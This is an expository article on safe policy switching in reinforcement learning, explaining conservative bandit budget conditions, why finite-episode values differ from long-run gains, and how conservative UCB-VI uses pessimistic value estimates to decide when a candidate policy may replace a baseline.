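# Safe policy switching in reinforcement learning: finite-episode guarantees from off-policy evaluation

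## The problem of replacing a working policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. In safe policy switching, an acceptable policy, or way of acting, is already in use. The program may try other policies only as long as its total reward stays close to what the existing one would have earned. Researchers also call this conservative exploration, or safety with respect to a baseline. The usual applications are in online marketing, healthcare, finance and robotics, where an organisation has a working system and suspects that a better one exists.

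*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses a small stock-control problem as a test. A shop sells one product and has room for six units. Each month the manager checks the stock and decides how many units to order. An order costs 4 plus 2 per unit, storage costs 1 per unit, and each unit sold brings in 8. Customers who find the shelf empty do not come back for the goods later. The manager's current rule is to top the stock up to four units whenever it falls below four. With monthly rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, this rule earns 0.565 a month on average and the best possible rule earns 0.603, about 7% more. A learning program could find the better rule, but it starts without information about demand. While gathering that information, it will sometimes order far too much or let the shelf run empty, and these losses come before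 any improvement.

### Terms

The shop is an example of a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (here the stock levels) and a set of actions in each state (the order sizes). The probabilities of each reward and next state are fixed and depend only on the current state and action. The learner does not know these probabilities. A policy gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The baseline policy is the acceptable one already in use, and a candidate policy is a new one the learner proposes to run next.

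Often the interaction comes in episodes, separate runs of a fixed number of steps, after which the process starts afresh. The number of steps is the horizon, H. A policy's value is its expected total reward over one episode:

V^π(s) = E[ r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) ], starting from s₁ = s and choosing actions by π.

Regret is the total reward lost compared with running the best policy from the start. Over K episodes, it is the sum of the differences between the best policy's value and the value of the policy that ran in each episode.

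A learner cannot observe these values directly, so it uses noisy samples of reward to compute confidence intervals. A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method that captures the true value with a stated probability. The lower end of the interval is a pessimistic estimate, which lies below the true value with high probability. "With high probability" means with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user sets δ to a small number such as 0.05.

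### Exploration by optimism

A learner that always repeats what has worked best so far can miss something better. A standard remedy is optimism, which means assigning every uncertain quantity its most favourable plausible value and then choosing whatever looks best. The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, which has no states. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions and receives a noisy reward. The upper-confidence-bound algorithm, UCB, takes each action's average reward so far, adds a margin that shrinks as the action is played more, and picks the action with the highest sum. Playing that action either earns good rewards or lowers its sum until the algorithm picks another. In a Markov decision process, applying the same reasoning to uncertain rewards and transitions produces an optimistic policy.

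The regret of such algorithms grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. That is a statement about the long run. At the start all the margins are wide, and the ranking of the actions reflects how little the learner has tried each one more than how good each one is. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, give a simple formula for the margin after n plays of an action, when there are K alternatives to the baseline and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1:

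margin = √( 2 ln(K n³ / δ) / n ).

With four alternatives and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.60 after 100 plays and 0.08 after 10,000. Average rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so it takes many plays to tell an action that averages 0.4 from one that averages 0.6, and an optimistic learner will keep playing both in the meantime.

In simulations, the damage comes early. Garcelon and colleagues ran an optimistic algorithm on a three-by-four grid with a goal and a pit, in episodes of ten steps, and checked whether its cumulative value stayed within 5% of a baseline that walks around the pit. In the first 300 episodes, a tenth of the run, it was below that floor 83% of the time. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, found a similar pattern in a learner that observes only which of two options a user prefers. Its cumulative score fell to 0.839 of the baseline's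 and stayed under the permitted 0.95 for roughly the first hundred of 10,000 rounds, yet it finished with the lowest regret in the comparison. An operator who shut such a system down in the first week would miss its later gains.

### Conservative bandits

The rule that later work carried into reinforcement learning comes from Wu and colleagues. They describe a fictional company, Zonlex, that lives on clicks on its website and cannot afford to be more than 10% short of its current revenue at any point in time. It could run a trial on a tenth of its traffic. But if the best page is only slightly better than the next best, the trial takes too long, and stopping it early throws away part of the improvement. Wu and colleagues instead let the learner experiment on everything, subject to a condition that must hold after every round t:

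r(a₁) + r(a₂) + … + r(a_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · r(a_b).

Here r(a) is the expected reward of action a, and a_b is the baseline action. The conservative level α is the fraction of baseline reward that the learner may lose (0.1 for Zonlex). The condition is on expected rewards, not observed ones, so a run of bad luck with a good action does not violate it.

The budget is the left side minus the right side. Each round of the baseline adds r(a_b) to the left side and only (1 − α) r(a_b) to the right, so the budget grows by α r(a_b). Playing an action worth less than (1 − α) r(a_b) shrinks it. The learner can therefore build up the budget by playing the baseline, then use it to try other actions.

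The learner does not know the true budget, so Conservative UCB, the algorithm of Wu and colleagues, uses a pessimistic estimate. In each round it finds the action that plain UCB would play and computes what the budget would be after playing it, using the lower end of the confidence interval as the reward for that action and for every earlier non-baseline action. If the result is not negative, it plays the action. Otherwise it plays the baseline. The condition holds in every round as long as all the intervals contain the true rewards, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ.

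Suppose the baseline is worth 0.5 and α is 0.1. Each baseline round then adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried action might be worth nothing, so the algorithm must subtract 0.45 for trying it, which takes nine baseline rounds to offset. If the action is really worth 0.6, the trial added 0.15 to the budget, but the algorithm cannot count on that yet. With the margin given above, the lower end of the action's interval rises above zero only after about a hundred plays, and by then the baseline has had to run about nine hundred times. The algorithm then revalues all the earlier plays of the action at this higher value, and the budget recovers.

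The arithmetic suggests that the extra regret comes from the estimates rather than the condition itself. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*. When they gave Conservative UCB the true budget instead of the pessimistic estimate, its regret was almost the same as that of unconstrained UCB. With estimated lower bounds, its regret was much higher. Regret therefore depends a good deal on how tight the lower bounds are.

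An algorithm could also satisfy the condition by playing only the baseline until the budget covers the most that UCB could lose, and experimenting afterwards. Wu and colleagues showed that this strategy's worst-case regret is larger than UCB's by a factor of order 1/(α r(a_b)), which is 20 in the example. Alternating between playing the baseline and experimenting adds only a term of order K/(α r(a_b)), up to logarithms, to UCB's regret. Wu and colleagues also proved that any algorithm satisfying the condition has a worst-case regret of at least that order, even if the condition has to hold only in the last round.

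Choosing one web page to show every visitor is a bandit problem, but choosing an advertisement for each visitor also requires taking the visitor into account. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each available action by a list of numerical features, which may depend on the visitor. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights that are the same for all actions, so a click on one advertisement is informative about others with similar features. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible weights and plays the optimistic action only if the condition holds under the least favourable weights in the set. Kazerouni and colleagues proved that it falls back on the baseline in only a finite number of rounds, however long it runs. In simulations with a hundred actions, it never broke the condition in the first 1,000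 rounds, while the unconstrained version often did, especially when α was small. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends the approach to rewards that are not linear in the features, including those that a neural network predicts.

Both founding papers first assume that the learner knows the baseline's expected reward, which is plausible for a system that has been running for years. Both also give versions that estimate this reward during learning, with regret of the same order.

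### Judging a policy that has never run

Even years of records from the baseline can leave a learner uncertain about other actions. Kazerouni and colleagues point out that such records can pin down the baseline's own reward but provide information about the unknown weights only in the directions that the baseline's actions cover. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, measured the effect in a simulated linear problem. A conservative learner that began with twenty past observations fell back on the baseline in 19.4% of rounds when the observations covered varied actions, and in 91.8% when they all came from the baseline. A refinement that reassesses past decisions as new data arrive reduced the second figure to 12.1%, so part of the problem was how the learner accounted for its past decisions. The rest was a lack of information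 about untried actions.

A candidate policy has never run, and the learner wants to know its value before running it. Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from data that other policies collected. This is possible because different policies can choose the same action in the same state. In the shop, there are 5,040 ways to assign one order size to each stock level, but only 28 combinations of stock level and order size. A month in which the manager had two units and ordered two more is evidence about every policy that orders two units when two are in stock, whichever policy the manager was following. Some methods reweight recorded episodes by how likely the candidate was to take the same actions, and others build a model of the process and evaluate the candidate in it.

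No method can make up for data that was never collected. The manager's rule never orders the stock above four units, so the shop sells four whether four customers come or six. Sales records from the baseline alone therefore cannot show whether a fifth or sixth unit would have sold, and a candidate that stocks six units depends on those sales. A sound pessimistic estimate for that candidate has to be low, even if the candidate is excellent.

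### When actions change the state

Unlike in a bandit problem, an action in a Markov decision process also affects later steps, so the bandit rule fails in two places.

Checking each action by its immediate reward is no longer enough. Suppose the shop has two units left and two customers come this month. The baseline orders two units for 8, pays 4 for storage and takes in 16, which leaves 4. A learner that orders nothing pays 2 for storage and takes in the same 16, which leaves 14, or 10 more than the baseline. But its shelf is now empty, and next month the baseline's rule has to order four units for 12 where it would otherwise have ordered two for 8. The learner is still ahead, though by less than the first month suggested. On the grid, judging actions by immediate reward can be much worse, because every step lowers the return by 2, whether it leads towards the pit or away from it, and falling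 in lowers it by 20.

Falling back on the baseline is also no longer a sure way to earn budget. The bandit argument assumes that the baseline action has the same expected reward whenever the learner plays it. In a Markov decision process, the baseline policy starts from whatever state the learner has reached, and it may do badly from there for some time. Garcelon and colleagues, who first analysed the problem in this setting, conclude that a learner needs extra caution before it departs from the baseline at all. The comparison changes too, because the learner should be measured against what the baseline would have earned had it run from the beginning, in states that the learner may never have visited.

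If the process restarts after every episode, the harm from a bad choice ends with the episode, and the value of a whole policy can replace the reward of a single action in the bandit condition. If the process never restarts, no episode boundary limits the harm, and it is much less clear which reward to count on each side of the condition.

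## Which reward the guarantee covers: long-run averages and finite episodes

The bandit condition adds up the expected rewards of single actions, but a Markov decision process requires a different measure of reward. Garcelon and colleagues chose the expected reward of the particular policies that the algorithm ran, after considering three alternatives: the long-run average reward of each policy, the rewards that the learner actually receives, and the reward that the whole algorithm earns on average. The choice matters most when episodes are short, because a policy that is better in the long run can be much worse over ten steps.

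### Long-run averages

The gain of a policy is its average reward per step over an infinite run:

g(π) = the limit, as T grows, of E[ r₁ + … + r_T ] / T.

Garcelon and colleagues assume that the process is ergodic, which means that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. The gain is then the same whatever the starting state. Each policy has a single number attached to it, as each bandit action does, and the bandit condition carries over directly:

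g(π₁) + … + g(π_t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · g(π_b) for every step t.

Here π_i is the policy in use at step i, and π_b is the baseline policy.

This condition requires the long-run averages of the policies a learner runs to be good enough when taken together. But the learner runs each policy for a limited time, and what a policy earns in that time depends on where it starts. In the shop, under a rule that keeps six units in stock, the first order costs 16 if the shelf is empty. Later orders, which replace only two units a month, cost 8. The baseline's total reward after t steps can likewise differ from t times its gain. Garcelon and colleagues rejected the condition because a learner could satisfy it and still perform poorly in practice.

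### Rewards actually received

An operator may care more about the money in the till, which suggests a condition on the rewards themselves:

r₁ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) · (r₁ᵇ + … + r_tᵇ) for every step t.

The left side is what the learner has received, and the right side is a fraction of what the baseline would have received. A guarantee in this form would protect the operator against bad luck as well as bad policies. Wu and colleagues also started from this form in their bandit paper, then replaced the rewards with their expected values.

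Garcelon and colleagues call the condition impossible to achieve, because even the optimal policy can violate it. Suppose the reward at each step is either 0 or 1, and the probability of a 1 is 0.6 under the optimal policy and 0.5 under the baseline. If the draws are independent, there is a 20% chance that the optimal policy receives 0 in the first step when the baseline would have received 1. The learner has then already broken the condition, even though it had no better choice.

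One could add an allowance for luck, which would have to grow with the square root of t. Garcelon and colleagues object that this makes the condition looser and looser. The allowance does grow in absolute terms, but it shrinks as a percentage of the expected total reward. If rewards average 0.5 per step with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard deviation of the total rises from 5 after 100 steps to 50 after 10,000, but falls from 10% to 1% of the expected total. The allowance is proportionally largest at the start, when an optimistic learner also loses the most reward.

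A condition on realised rewards is achievable in some bandit problems, however. Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, guarantee one with certainty, not just with high probability:

r₁ + … + r_t ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀ for every round t.

They can do this because they assume that the baseline action, which they call the default arm, gives a known constant reward μ₀ above zero. With a small change, the algorithm also allows this reward to be random within a known interval above zero. The rewards of the other actions lie between 0 and 1, so no action can reduce the total. Before playing the action that an ordinary bandit algorithm recommends, their algorithm checks whether the total so far would still meet the condition if that action gave no reward. If not, it plays the default arm.

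If μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, nine rounds of the default arm earn 4.5, which is exactly the floor after ten rounds, so the learner can try another arm in the tenth. If that arm pays 1, the total rises to 5.5, and the learner can make two more trials even if both pay nothing. Conservative UCB also waits nine rounds, but it cannot use the lucky reward as soon. Du and colleagues note that counting received rewards makes their algorithm less conservative. They also prove that the extra regret from playing the default arm stays below a constant, however long the algorithm runs.

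Wu and colleagues had used a similar test in 2016 for adversarial bandits, in which the rewards can follow any sequence. They too gave the default arm a fixed reward. Their bound on the extra regret was of order 1/(α μ₀)², larger than the 1/(α μ₀) in the ordinary setting, and they left open whether a better algorithm or analysis could close the gap.

Both results depend on the constant default reward, because it means the learner knows the right side of the condition exactly and can always add to its budget by playing the default arm. A web page whose reward is 1 if a visitor clicks and 0 otherwise does not have a constant reward if each visitor counts as a round. In a Markov decision process, the baseline's reward also depends on the state, and the learner does not observe the states that the baseline would have reached. Garcelon and colleagues are therefore right about the general problem,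 but "impossible" does not apply to every case. If the baseline's total reward were known and the same in every episode, the test of Du and colleagues would work with episodes in place of rounds.

With more knowledge of the system, a learner can have a similar guarantee even when the baseline's results vary. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that maximises expected reward while limiting a separate cost, such as the backlog of jobs in a data centre. At every step h of every episode, the cost so far may not exceed (1 + λ) times what an existing policy would have incurred, plus an allowance of h · b, where the operator chooses λ and b. The algorithm needs advance bounds on how sharply costs and next states can change when an action changes, and on how far apart two runs of the existing policy can drift if they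 start from slightly different states. It uses these bounds to calculate how far it can safely depart from the existing policy's action at each step. In a simulation of job scheduling, it never exceeded the cost limit. Because the restriction on actions is permanent, the algorithm may never match the best unrestricted policy, however much it learns.

### Expected rewards

Taking expectations removes the effect of luck, but there are two ways to do it. The broader way is to average over everything that could happen when the algorithm runs:

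E[ r₁ + … + r_t, running the algorithm ] ≥ (1 − α) · E[ r₁ + … + r_t, running π_b ] for every step t.

Both sides start from the same state. The left side includes runs in which different early rewards would have led the algorithm to choose different policies. Garcelon and colleagues consider this requirement reasonable because it accounts for the states that the learner's own choices lead to. They rejected it because the learner cannot check it, since the left side is an average over many runs and the learner has data from only one. The learner could build a model of the process and simulate its own algorithm in it, but that would take an enormous amount of computation, and the error in the estimate would grow with t.

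An average over runs can also hide bad runs. Suppose the baseline is worth 5 per episode, and early luck leads the learner to settle on a policy worth 8 in half of all runs and one worth 2 in the other half. The average is 5, so the condition holds, but an operator who runs the system once has an even chance of losing 60% of the baseline's reward.

The narrower way, which Garcelon and colleagues adopted, is to hold the policies fixed at those that the learner actually ran:

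For every step t, the expected total reward through step t from running π₁, …, π_t is at least (1 − α) times the expected total reward from running π_b over the same steps.

The expectation now covers only the rewards and transitions that these policies could have produced. The policies themselves still depend on luck, so the condition can hold in one run and fail in another. It must hold with high probability, which rules out the learner that settles on a policy worth 2 in half of its runs. As with the bandit condition, which has the same form, bad luck with a good policy is not a violation. This version also uses total reward instead of gains, and a learner can check it with data from a single run.

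The formula treats the policies as fixed in advance. Suppose the learner changes its ordering rule in month 50 because the shelf is full. The condition evaluates the new rule from all the stock levels the shop might have had in month 50, not just from a full shelf. Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge this by calling the left side of the condition a pseudo-performance. The problem disappears if the process restarts from the same state after each episode and the learner changes policy only between episodes.

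For bandits, Wu and colleagues showed that a learner can also satisfy the broader condition without having to estimate it. Suppose the narrower condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ at a slightly stricter level, α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ). Because expected rewards are never negative, the average over all runs is at least

(1 − δ) · (1 − α′) = 1 − α

times the baseline's reward. With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.0001, the stricter level is 0.0999, so the change costs almost nothing. The same arithmetic works for episodes, because the expected reward of each new episode, given everything that came before, is the value of the policy that the learner chose for it. Another approach is to prove a bound on the expectation in advance. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) does this for a class of bandit problems, in which the expected cumulative loss relative to a fixed baseline grows only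 logarithmically.

### Sums of episode values

Now suppose that every episode has H steps and begins in the same state, and that the learner runs one policy per episode. The total expected reward splits into one term for each episode, and each term is the value of the policy that ran in it. With V(π) short for the value of π from the starting state, the adopted condition becomes:

V(π₁) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π_b) for every episode k.

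Each run of the baseline adds a fixed amount, α V(π_b), to the budget, as in a bandit problem, because every episode starts afresh. The condition applies only at the end of each episode, so a policy may fall behind in early steps if it catches up by the last step.

Later work has kept this form. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses it for both bandits and reinforcement learning, treating a bandit as a process with one state and one-step episodes. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) applies it to problems with continuous states and actions. Two stricter versions still use expected rewards. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires every episode to meet the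 floor, and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) requires the same of every round in a bandit problem.

### How gain and total reward are related

The gain leaves out what a policy earns or loses before it settles down. The bias measures this. For a starting state s, it is the expected sum of the differences between the reward at each step and the gain:

h(s) = E[ (r₁ − g) + (r₂ − g) + (r₃ − g) + … ], starting from s.

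If the sum keeps oscillating, the definition uses the long-run average of the partial sums instead. The difference between two states' biases is the total extra reward from starting in one rather than the other, as *A Note on the Bias and Kemeny's Constant in Markov Reward Processes* (2024) explains.

The bias gives an exact formula for the reward over any number of steps. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, derives it in a few lines. The sum that defines h(s) consists of the first difference plus the bias of whichever state comes next, so

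h(s) = r(s) − g + E[ h(next state) ],

where r(s) is the expected reward in state s under the policy. Rearranging this for step i gives

E[ r_i ] = g + E[ h(s_i) ] − E[ h(s_{i+1}) ].

When we add up these equations for steps 1 to t, every bias term in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and last remain:

E[ r₁ + … + r_t ] = t · g + h(s₁) − E[ h(s_{t+1}) ].

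The expected reward over t steps is t times the gain, plus the bias of the starting state, minus the expected bias of the state where the run ends.

The span of the bias, written sp(h), is its largest value minus its smallest. The expected bias at the end is an average of values of h, so it cannot differ from the bias at the start by more than the span. It follows that

t · g − sp(h) ≤ E[ r₁ + … + r_t ] ≤ t · g + sp(h).

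The width of this range does not depend on t, so it matters less as t grows. In the shop, the baseline's gain is 0.565 a month and the span of its bias is 0.651. Over one month, the range is wider than the gain. Over a year, the baseline's expected total lies within 0.65 of 6.78, or about 10% either way. Over ten years, the margin is about 1%. An operator who allows a loss of 5% could not judge a single year by gains alone.

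### An example with ten-step episodes

Suppose the baseline earns 0.5 at every step. A candidate policy starts in state A, where it earns nothing. At each step it moves to state B with probability 0.1, and once there it stays and earns 1 per step. Its gain, or long-run average reward, is 1, twice the baseline's.

The candidate spends ten steps in A on average if nothing cuts the run short, and each of them earns 1 less than the gain. The bias of A is therefore −10, the bias of B is 0, and the span is 10. After t steps, the probability that the candidate is still in A is 0.9^t, and the formula gives

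expected reward over t steps = t − 10 + 10 · 0.9^t.

For ten steps this is 10 − 10 + 3.49 = 3.49. The baseline earns 5.

| Steps | Steps × gain | Candidate's expected reward | Baseline's reward | Lower bound from the span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.90 | 2.5 | −5 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.49 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 16 | 7.85 | 8 | 6 |
| 17 | 17 | 8.67 | 8.5 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | 11.22 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 40.05 | 25 | 40 |

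The candidate's expected total reward exceeds the baseline's only in episodes of at least 17 steps. A test that compares gains approves the candidate for any episode length, because its gain is 1 and the baseline's is 0.5. If episodes last ten steps, the candidate restarts at A each time and doesn't run long enough for its average reward to get close to its gain. Over a hundred of these episodes, it is expected to earn 349, compared with 500 for the baseline and a floor of 450 when α is 0.1. The expected loss stays at 30% however many episodes the learner runs.

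A test on values would correctly rule out a permanent switch to the candidate. Each candidate episode falls 1.01 short of the floor of 4.5, and each baseline episode adds 0.5 to the budget. A learner that knew these values could therefore run the candidate once after three baseline episodes.

The span bound also prevents the mistake, but it is much more pessimistic. Over ten steps, it guarantees the candidate a reward of only 10 − 10 = 0, which already follows from rewards never being negative. With that estimate, the learner needs nine baseline episodes to offset one candidate episode, instead of three. Estimating the ten-step value directly avoids this extra caution.

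Even if the test compares values correctly, individual episodes can still go badly after a switch. With 20-step episodes, the candidate has an expected return of 11.22 and the baseline 10, so the condition permits a permanent switch. But in about 14% of those episodes, the candidate will not reach B in time to earn any reward.

Comparing gains can also be misleading in the other direction. Boone gives an example in which one policy earns 1 per step, while another collects a one-off bonus and then earns slightly less than 1 per step. If the bonus is 5 and the later loss is 0.1 per step, the second policy is ahead for the first 49 steps. Ranking by gain still puts the first policy higher, even when every episode lasts only ten steps.

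A higher gain does guarantee a higher total eventually. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) includes a proof that if one policy has a higher average reward than another, there is some number of steps after which its expected total is always higher. The proof does not give a formula for that number, but the span bounds do. Policy 1 must be ahead of policy 2 once

t > ( sp(h₁) + sp(h₂) ) / ( g₁ − g₂ ).

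In the example, the bound is (10 + 0)/0.5 = 20 steps, a little above the true figure of 17. In the shop, the best rule earns only 0.038 a month more than the baseline, and the span of the baseline's bias alone equals about 17 months of that difference. The best rule may move ahead sooner, but these bounds don't guarantee it.

The span is large when a policy takes a long time to reach the states where it earns well. For ergodic processes, Boone shows that the span is at most the longest expected travel time between two states, under any policy, multiplied by the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that, in general, no fixed number of samples is enough to obtain a tight upper bound on the span of the optimal policy's bias. A learner with fixed-length episodes can avoid this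 problem by estimating values directly. Without episodes, there is no fixed horizon for defining a value, and Garcelon and colleagues base their test on the lower span bound, using pessimistic estimates of each policy's gain and bias.

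## The switching test for finite episodes

Garcelon and colleagues turned the condition on episode values into an algorithm, conservative UCB-VI. It adds a safety test to UCB-VI (upper confidence bound value iteration), an optimistic algorithm for problems with a small enough number of states and actions to list in a table. At the start of each episode, the learner takes these steps:

1. Estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from past data, with a margin of error for each.
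2. Compute the optimistic policy, which becomes the candidate.
3. Compute a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's value.
4. Check whether the total for all policies so far, including the candidate, would still clear the floor.
5. Run the candidate for the whole episode if it would, and the baseline if not.

The learner tests once per episode and never changes policy partway through. Any optimistic algorithm can replace UCB-VI in the second step, because the safety argument does not depend on how the candidate policy was chosen.

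### Estimates and margins

For each state s and action a, the learner records the average reward r̂(s, a) and the fraction p̂(s′ | s, a) of visits that led to each next state s′. It then computes an uncertainty bonus b(s, a), which is the sum of a reward margin and a transition margin. With S states, A actions, K planned episodes, rewards between 0 and 1, and N visits to the pair so far, the proof by Garcelon and colleagues uses margins of this form:

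reward margin = 2 √( ln(3KSA/δ) / N )

transition margin = H √( 2S ln(3KSA/δ) / N )

The factor H appears because a wrong guess about the next state can affect the reward of every remaining step. With probability at least 1 − δ, the margins are large enough for all states and actions in all episodes.

The margins apply to states and actions, so the learner does not need a separate margin for each policy. In the shop, one set of 28 margins covers all 5,040 ordering rules for a single month, and all 5,040¹² for a year if the rule can change from month to month. For this to work, the transition margin must allow for any next-state values between 0 and H, because the learner cannot know in advance which policies it will evaluate.

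To find the candidate policy, the learner plans backwards from the last step. In each state, it picks the action with the highest sum of estimated reward, bonus and estimated value of the next state. The policy can depend on the step as well as the state. For example, a shop that closes after twelve months should order less in the twelfth month than in the first.

### The pessimistic value

The pessimistic estimate comes from a similar backward calculation, with two changes. The learner subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, and it follows the candidate's actions instead of choosing the best ones. Let V_i(s) be the candidate's true expected reward from step i to the end of the episode, starting in state s, and let L_i(s) be the pessimistic estimate of it. If the candidate takes action a in state s at step i, then

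L_i(s) = r̂(s, a) − b(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · L_{i+1}(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so L_{H+1} = 0. If the candidate chooses among several actions at random, the learner averages the right side over them.

Garcelon and colleagues prove by induction that L_i(s) never exceeds V_i(s) as long as the margins hold. After the last step, both are zero. Now suppose that L_{i+1} is at most V_{i+1} in every state. The true value at step i is

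V_i(s) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V_{i+1}(s′).

Subtracting this from the formula for L_i(s), and splitting the bonus into its two margins, gives

L_i(s) − V_i(s) = [ r̂ − r − reward margin ] + [ Σ p̂ · L_{i+1} − Σ p · V_{i+1} − transition margin ].

The first bracket cannot be positive, because the estimated reward exceeds the true one by at most the reward margin. Replacing L_{i+1} with V_{i+1} in the second bracket cannot make it smaller, since V_{i+1} is at least as large and probabilities are never negative. The second bracket then becomes Σ (p̂ − p) · V_{i+1} minus the transition margin, which is by definition at least as large as that sum. So the second bracket is not positive either, and L_i(s) ≤ V_i(s). Repeating the argument for each earlier step extends the bound to step 1.

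The candidate with states A and B from the earlier example shows how much the bonuses matter. It earns nothing in A, moves to B with probability 0.1 at each step, and earns 1 per step in B. Suppose the learner's estimates happen to be exactly right, but its bonus is 0.1 in A and 0.3 in B, which it has visited less. At step 10, the pessimistic values are −0.1 in A and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in B. At step 9, the value in B is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, and the value in A is

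0 − 0.1 + 0.9 · (−0.1) + 0.1 · 0.7 = −0.12.

Continuing back to step 1 gives 1.79 in A, while the true value is 3.49. The difference of 1.70 is the average total bonus the candidate would collect, from about 6.5 steps in A and 3.5 in B. With the baseline worth 5 and α = 0.1, the learner must run six baseline episodes before it can try this candidate. It would need three if it knew the true value, and nine with the span bound.

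A value of −0.1 is lower than it needs to be, because rewards are never negative. Replacing negative results with zero keeps the estimate valid and raises it slightly, to 1.84 in this example. Wu and colleagues do this in their bandit algorithm, but Garcelon and colleagues leave it out of their recursion.

The replacement by zero makes a large difference when the bonuses are large. In a grid of twelve squares with four actions, ten steps per episode, 3,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the two margins add up to about 204/√N. For an untried action the formula uses N = 1, so the bonus is about 204, although no policy can earn more than 10 in an episode. Without the replacement by zero, and with α = 0.05, the learner would have to run more than 400 baseline episodes before it could try the first candidate. Even if the learner spent all 30,000 steps on a single state and action, that pair's bonus would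 be about 1.2, more than the highest possible reward for a step.

With these margins, the pessimistic value would stay at zero throughout the run, and the learner could try one candidate after every 19 baseline episodes. It would be safe but would learn very slowly, so a practical version needs narrower margins. In their experiments, which had no episodes, Garcelon and colleagues used margins that shrink when the observed rewards and transitions vary little.

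An optimistic candidate policy often looks good because it uses actions that the learner has rarely tried. Those actions have large bonuses, so the policy's pessimistic value is low. The candidates that would provide the most information therefore tend to need the largest budget.

For the same reason, the pessimistic calculation has to follow the candidate's own actions. The tabular version in the appendix of Yang and colleagues, who developed the reduction-based framework, takes the best action at each step instead. That gives a lower bound on the value of the best policy, and this bound can exceed the candidate's true value. Suppose an episode has one step and two actions, both with an estimated reward of 0.5. The familiar action has a bonus of 0.05 and the untried one a bonus of 0.5. The optimistic candidate selects the untried action, whose pessimistic value is 0, but the maximum pessimistic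 value is 0.45, from the familiar action. If the untried action's true value is 0.2, then 0.45 is not a lower bound on it. The general theorem of Yang and colleagues requires a lower bound for each policy the learner runs, so the problem is limited to this recursion.

### The condition the learner checks

Write L(π) for the pessimistic value of π at step 1, from the starting state. Suppose the learner has run the baseline n times before episode k and candidates in the other k − 1 − n episodes. It runs the new candidate π_k if

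[ sum of L(π_j) over earlier candidate episodes ] + L(π_k) + n · V(π_b) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π_b).

The test differs from the real condition only on the left side, where pessimistic values replace the candidates' true values. If the margins hold, no pessimistic value exceeds the true one, so the true total is at least as high as the left side and meets the floor whenever the test passes.

If the test fails, the learner runs the baseline, which always adds to the true budget, so if the condition held before the episode, it also holds after it. In the first episode, the baseline satisfies the condition by itself. The condition therefore holds after every episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A failed test means only that the learner cannot yet rule out a violation, not that the candidate is bad.

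Garcelon and colleagues also allow episodes to begin in different states, in any sequence, as long as the learner sees the starting state before it chooses a policy. Each value in the condition is then the value from that episode's starting state, so a baseline episode adds more to the budget when the baseline has a higher value from that state. If the baseline has positive value from every starting state, as their regret analysis requires, the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the length of the run.

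Yang and colleagues rearrange the same condition into a form that makes the arithmetic easier. Each candidate episode has a shortfall of (1 − α) V(π_b) − L(π), and each baseline episode has a surplus of α V(π_b). The test passes if the candidates' total shortfall, including the new episode's, is no larger than the total surplus.

### The budget in numbers

Suppose the baseline is worth 10 per episode and α is 0.1. The floor then rises by 9 per episode, so each baseline episode adds 1 to the margin above it. The first candidate has a pessimistic value of 4, a shortfall of 5 against that rise, so the learner must run the baseline five times first. If the candidate runs in the sixth episode, the counted total is 50 + 4 = 54, which equals the floor of 9 × 6.

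Next, the learner proposes a second candidate with a pessimistic value of 7. This candidate's shortfall is 2, and the learner has no savings left, so it needs two more baseline episodes.

| Episodes | Policy | Counted value per episode | Counted total | Floor | Counted budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Baseline | 10 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| 6 | First candidate | 4 | 54 | 54 | 0 |
| 7–8 | Baseline | 10 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
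| 9 | Second candidate | 7 | 81 | 81 | 0 |

The true budget may be much larger. If the first candidate's true value is 12, the true total after six episodes is 62, which is 8 above the floor. A high reward in episode 6 does not justify counting that amount, because one good episode could be luck.

When pessimistic values cannot fall below zero, a learner with no accumulated surplus runs at most (1 − α)/α baseline episodes before its next trial. This limit is 9 episodes for α = 0.1, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

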